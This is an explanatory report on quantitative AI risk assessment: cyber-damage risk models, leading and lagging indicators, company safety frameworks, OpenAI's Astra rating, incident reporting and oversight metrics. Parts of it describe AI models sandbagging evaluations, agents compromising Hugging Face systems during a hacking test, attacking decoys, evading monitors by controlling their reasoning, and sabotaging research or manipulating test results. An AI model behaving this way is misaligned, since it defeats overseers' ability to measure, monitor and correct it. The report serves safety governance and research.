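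Murray and colleagues conclude that more exercises like this one would not settle the disagreement about what success in an exercise implies about real attacks. They recommend tests closer to the real activity. They also note some ordinary weaknesses of the pilot, including the small sample, the short time and the fixed order of tasks from easy to hard, which some participants felt had pushed their estimates up slightly.

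### Results for nine kinds of attack

The later study gave experts weeks instead of minutes, but recruiting them was still hard. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. A human expert then checked the output for implausible values.

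In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with the AI models available in October 2025 than without AI, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The two exceptions were espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, where the estimates for several factors fell slightly below the baseline. The explanation given by the simulated experts was that AI tools of that generation could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a small chance of very high values. Part of the apparent fall is therefore probably an artefact of the method.

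For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' estimates produced these totals:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million can't be compared with the baseline of $102 million, even though the two are close. The baseline is a product of best guesses, whereas $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher average.

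In the first row, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th. Suppose a company would tolerate average damage of $500 million a year from this scenario. In both rows, the most likely value is within that limit and the 95th percentile is far above it. The right KRI threshold would then depend mainly on how cautious the company wants to be, and much less on the benchmark score.

The human experts differed even more. They roughly agreed on probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were much further apart, especially on harder tasks. A minority of very high estimates pulled the average increase in damage above the middle half of the distribution. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimate of the increase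 in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

Some experts also seemed not to know when they were outliers. A person whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range. It was 0.80 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with a mean of 0.38. One participant gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

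Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They publish the figures so that others can identify points of disagreement, and they consider comparisons between factors or scenarios more useful for now.

### Where the link can break

Benchmarks become less useful as indicators as AI models improve. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 60%, the value in the fictional threshold. Once an AI model solves the hardest task the experts considered, the risk model gives the same damage estimate for it and every stronger successor.

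The 60% figure depends on how one counts the tasks. Murray and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks its developer ran. If the tasks the developer did not run count as failures, the score falls to 48%. A company that writes a threshold into its policy has to set the counting rules in advance, or it can argue afterwards about whether its model crossed the threshold.

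Converting the score to a KRI level loses further precision. Murray and colleagues took a score of 48% to mean that the AI model could solve tasks of up to about 45 minutes. But the human experts had assessed only five Cybench tasks, and the hardest one below that limit had taken the fastest team 11 minutes. The risk model therefore used the estimates for an AI model that could do 11-minute tasks, which probably understated the risk.

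When a benchmark becomes too easy, a company can replace it with a harder one, but the experts then have to start again. SaferAI estimates that this takes up to a month of part-time work for each risk model, by people who know both AI and the relevant field.

A second weakness is the benchmarks' limited relevance to some estimates. Neither benchmark tests social engineering or negotiation, yet the ransomware model ties the size of the ransom to Cybench scores. Murray and colleagues concede that ransom size and Cybench scores are probably not closely related. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic doubted that benchmark scores reveal much about the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model with strong hacking abilities. The respondent accepted that relying on two benchmarks is probably the method's main limitation. SaferAI is working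 to add other indicators, including simulated company networks, transcripts of what AI models do, and records of incidents.

The same critic guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would be better than building a risk model. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports estimates of this kind. When respondents assumed that a particular AI capability for making worms (programs that spread by themselves) was widely available, their median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The estimated probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. GovAI, too, stresses the small sample and high uncertainty.

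Murray and colleagues recognise that splitting a scenario into too many steps can make estimates worse. An expert who judges the overall outcome may allow for routes to harm that no diagram includes, and experts who judge small steps may each imagine a different attack. They argue for splitting because it shows where people disagree and which step a safeguard should target. A direct estimate may well be more accurate, but it gives a company less guidance on what to do about the risk.

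Uplift studies test more directly whether a high benchmark score translates into real help for attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one such study at RAND. But nobody can run a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers attack a weapons manufacturer, and a trial can include only AI models that already exist. Benchmarks let experts consider a capability before any AI model has it, which is necessary if a company wants to set thresholds before training.

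All of this assumes that the score reflects what the AI model can do. The score may be too low because the testers gave the model poor tools or too few attempts, or because the model recognised the test and deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Such an error affects every factor tied to the benchmark, so neither more experts nor more simulation runs would reduce it. Murray and colleagues propose adding the probability of an underestimated score to the risk model. They expect this probability to influence the result more than any other quantity, but they don't say how to estimate it.

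The risk models also leave out factors that may push the estimates in the opposite direction. For example, they include no new defences, although defenders can use AI too. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

The hardest problem is finding out whether the estimates are right. Agreement between human and simulated experts is weak evidence, since both can be wrong. If a type of attack has never happened, the only check on an estimate is that a long period without one limits how high the annual risk can plausibly have been. Estimates for cybercrime are easier to check because it is frequent. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that attacks per gang will rise substantially once AI models solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to see this in their data. But it would be hard to attribute a rise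 to a particular level of capability, because AI models and criminal habits change at the same time.

SaferAI defends numerical estimates on the grounds that they can at least be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the statistics show no change, somebody has to revise the model, whereas a warning that AI will "significantly" increase risk is compatible with almost any outcome. Murray and colleagues also plan to register predictions before uplift studies begin, so that they can't adjust the predictions afterwards.

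## Leading and lagging indicators in AI companies' practice

Campos and colleagues do not use the terms "leading" and "lagging", so sorting their indicators this way is an interpretation. It helps show how much time each indicator leaves a company to act. The table sorts their main examples by when a company can first measure them.

| Indicator | First available | What has already happened | What may still follow |
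|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | During training | The model has gained a dangerous ability | Theft, misuse or escape |
| Jailbreak benchmark score | Before release | Testers have found gaps in the safeguards | Users find the same gaps |
| Jailbroken API interactions per month | After release | Users have got past the safeguards | Somebody uses the output to do harm |
| Incidents found in API logs | After release, usually last | Harm has occurred | More or worse harm |

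The monthly count of jailbroken interactions is a lagging indicator of safeguard failure, but it can be a leading indicator of harm if the harm happens after the count is reported. Suppose a filter fails on 3 March and a criminal obtains working malware, which the company notices on 1 April in its March figures. If the criminal attacks in May, the company has had a month to fix the filter and suspend the account, but if the attack comes on 10 March, the figures arrive three weeks too late. A monthly count can therefore give warning of a slow project, such as building a biological weapon, but is unlikely to give warning of a phishing campaign.

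External KRIs can also be both leading and lagging. A rise in criminals' use of language models is a lagging indicator of crimes they have already committed with other companies' models, but it may be a leading indicator of crimes committed with the company's own models.

### What companies had committed to by 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI's researchers, assesses the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. It scores each one on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

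The scores for numerical indicators were especially low:

| Criterion | Scores of the 12 companies | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative KRI thresholds | 8 scored 10% or less | OpenAI stands out |
| External KRIs | 10 scored 10% or less | Google DeepMind, 50% |
| Quantitative containment KCIs | 10 scored 0% | Google DeepMind, 50% |
| Quantitative deployment KCIs | All scored 10% or less | None above 10% |

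No company committed to anything like a maximum jailbreak success rate of 1%. Google DeepMind earned its score for containment by referring to RAND's security levels. Its score for external KRIs is more debatable, because the evidence includes the lab's own progress in speeding up AI research, which is external to the model but not to the company.

Companies also had firmer plans for monitoring capabilities than safeguards. Anthropic received full marks for scheduling evaluations by both elapsed time and growth in computing power, and Naver planned to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. The best score for checking that safeguards still work was 43%, and six companies scored 10% or less.

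OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is unusual in being numerical. It applies when progress equivalent to a new model generation, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. The threshold could be a leading indicator of the harms feared from runaway self-improvement, but it is a lagging indicator of the acceleration. If "several months" means three, the company would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. It would need an earlier signal, such as a test of research skills, to prepare safeguards in time.

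Companies can also remove thresholds they have published. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The law gives published thresholds some force, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague, because outsiders can more easily prove that a company failed to meet a specific number.

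SaferAI derived its criteria from its own framework, so a company can score low because it manages risk differently rather than badly. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. The researchers scored documents rather than practice, so a company that measures jailbreaks every day without promising to do so gets no credit, while another can get points for a threshold that is far too high. The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on SaferAI's judgement, but anyone can check whether a framework contains a number.

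### Weaker pledges to pause

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That version committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not provide the required safeguards. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, calls version 3 a "walk-back on pause commitments" and recommends reversing it. According to the index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some companies now make pausing conditional on what competitors do.

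The hold rule that Campos and colleagues propose makes no exception for what competitors do, but version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already included one. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the total risk. This argument has some merit, since one company's pause does not remove a danger that others continue to create. But if every company reasons this way, each can cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason to weaken its own.

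Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a simultaneous pause by many companies. The Future of Life Institute objects that the proposals do not define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. Without a defined trigger, no company would be obliged to pause, whatever value an indicator reached.

For safety frameworks, the index gives Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and recommends that all three adopt measurable thresholds. These results agree with SaferAI's findings but do not fully corroborate them, because the index grades frameworks on the same four areas that make up SaferAI's framework (risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance).

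### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. Before confirming the rating, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, tighter network access, stronger protection of the weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*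 (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

OpenAI did not base the rating on any single score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the material had been in the training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert testing, Astra also broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Because the threshold was written in words, OpenAI could still apply it after Astra had reached the benchmark's maximum score, but outsiders cannot easily check how OpenAI interpreted "many" or "hardened".

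The rating required safeguards against misuse by people and against unauthorised actions by the model, during development and before release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, applied stricter limits to high-risk accounts, added monitors that can stop the model mid-task, and initially restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It released the model on 3 September.

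One published result, the refusal rate on OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, could serve as a deployment KCI. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Requests that the model does not refuse still face further filters. The safeguard improved, but OpenAI gives no refusal rate that Astra had to reach, so readers cannot tell whether 91.5% was enough.

OpenAI acted more in line with the hold rule than the index's account of weakened pledges suggests. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and held back some large training runs until stricter security was in place. However, OpenAI itself set the requirements and decided when it had met them.

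Some of these delays followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while working on a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym, compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to secure its infrastructure. It then turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a new test, with decoys that a model could attack instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI had used a lagging event to build a leading indicator for later models, though a model that recognises the test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

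### Reporting incidents and near misses

Other companies can learn from such an event only if they hear about it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare what the law requires developers to report. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
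- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A developer has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the definition of an incident, only the clause on deception covers events that have not yet caused harm. The theft of a model's weights is a complete failure of containment, but it does not count under the first clause if nobody is hurt. An event like the one at Hugging Face would also appear to fall outside the definition, unless it injured someone, caused catastrophic harm or involved deceiving the developer.

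The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more narrowly still, as harm that has occurred, such as a death, serious damage to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This leaves out near misses. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The Office could therefore receive the thresholds in a company's framework but no count of its near misses.

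Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although several older industries have one. They cite two Georgetown University researchers, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, who want companies to report all incidents and near misses, however minor. One reason for broad reporting is that harms that look insignificant individually can be severe in total. However, it also creates more work for companies and authorities.

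The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers voluntary information sharing. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that very broad reporting duties would bury the serious cases and make companies less candid, since sharing an early warning might trigger a legal obligation or a penalty. In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are taking part.

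The argument about candour is plausible, but the Forum represents the companies that would have to report. It says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements but does not identify them. Sharing among six companies also gives a regulator no count to compare over time. Confidential reporting of near misses, with protection from penalties for those who report, would partly address both concerns.

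### Measuring oversight inside companies

Companies increasingly use AI to write their code and run their experiments, so some near misses now occur inside the company. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for this work. They call capability evaluations "leading indicators" of the automation of AI research. Three of their other metrics concern whether people can still catch what goes wrong:

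- **Oversight red-teaming** measures how often a company's monitoring catches an AI system that testers have told to sabotage experiments or plant backdoors.
- **Oversight effectiveness retrospectives** measure what share of AI-generated work turns out to have defects, how serious these are and how long they went unnoticed, broken down by how closely people reviewed the work.
- **AI subversion incidents** are real attempts by AI systems to undermine research, for example by manipulating test results. The company records how it detected each attempt, how severe it was and whether it seemed deliberate.

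The red-teaming metric is a leading indicator and the incident count is a lagging one, so a company can check them against each other, as in HSE's dual assurance. In a hypothetical quarter, monitoring catches 60% of planted attempts and finds 12 real ones. If real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 20, and about eight went unnoticed. Real attempts may well be harder to catch, because a system that tries to evade detection on its own initiative may choose moments that testers did not think of. Chan and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the observed count could be far below the true one.

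A drop in monitor flags can mean that a model behaves better or that the monitors have become less sensitive. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and can sometimes evade the monitors when told to. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra does behave better, but the drop in flags alone cannot establish this.

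*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs that controls are weakening before any incident occurs. It describes how a company can weaken several controls at once through decisions that each seem reasonable. Staff grant permission exceptions and don't revoke them, delete alert rules that have never caught anything, review more AI-written code with the same number of people, and leave monitors tuned to the old model when a new one arrives.

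To detect this drift, Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how much activity the monitors cover, the time from alert to intervention, the amount of AI-written code awaiting each reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions. These measures resemble a chemical plant's count of overdue repairs. The researchers used public documents to describe a generic company, so their work shows how drift could happen but is not evidence that it is happening. They note that current regulation does not generally require such figures. Because some of the figures could help an attacker, they propose publishing only totals and giving the details to an auditor in confidence.

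### Near misses and irreversible harm

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues against relying on lagging data. Aviation and other industries became safer by learning from accidents, but an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI might leave no second chance. Capabilities may also improve faster than companies can build safeguards.

This is a decisive objection to waiting for catastrophes, but not to counting small failures, which HSE recommends. Jailbreaks, missed alerts and sabotage attempts may be frequent enough to make counting them useful. Even a single incident can lead to changes, as when OpenAI revised its training security and its tests after one that fell far short of a catastrophe.

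Small failures provide evidence about the risk of a disaster when they get past the same safeguards that a disaster would. A jailbreak that produces a phishing email may exploit the same filter gap as one that produces instructions for a weapon, so counting the first kind gives some evidence about the second. Phishing then leaves victims and complaints, but someone building a biological weapon works out of the company's sight and produces no further near misses for it to count. If a model hides its attempts at sabotage, the company may count the fewest when the danger is greatest.

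A record of near misses also becomes outdated quickly, because each new model can do more damage when a safeguard fails, even if the safeguard fails no more often than before. Companies can learn from near misses how well their controls work, but they need capability evaluations to judge how much damage the next failure could do.
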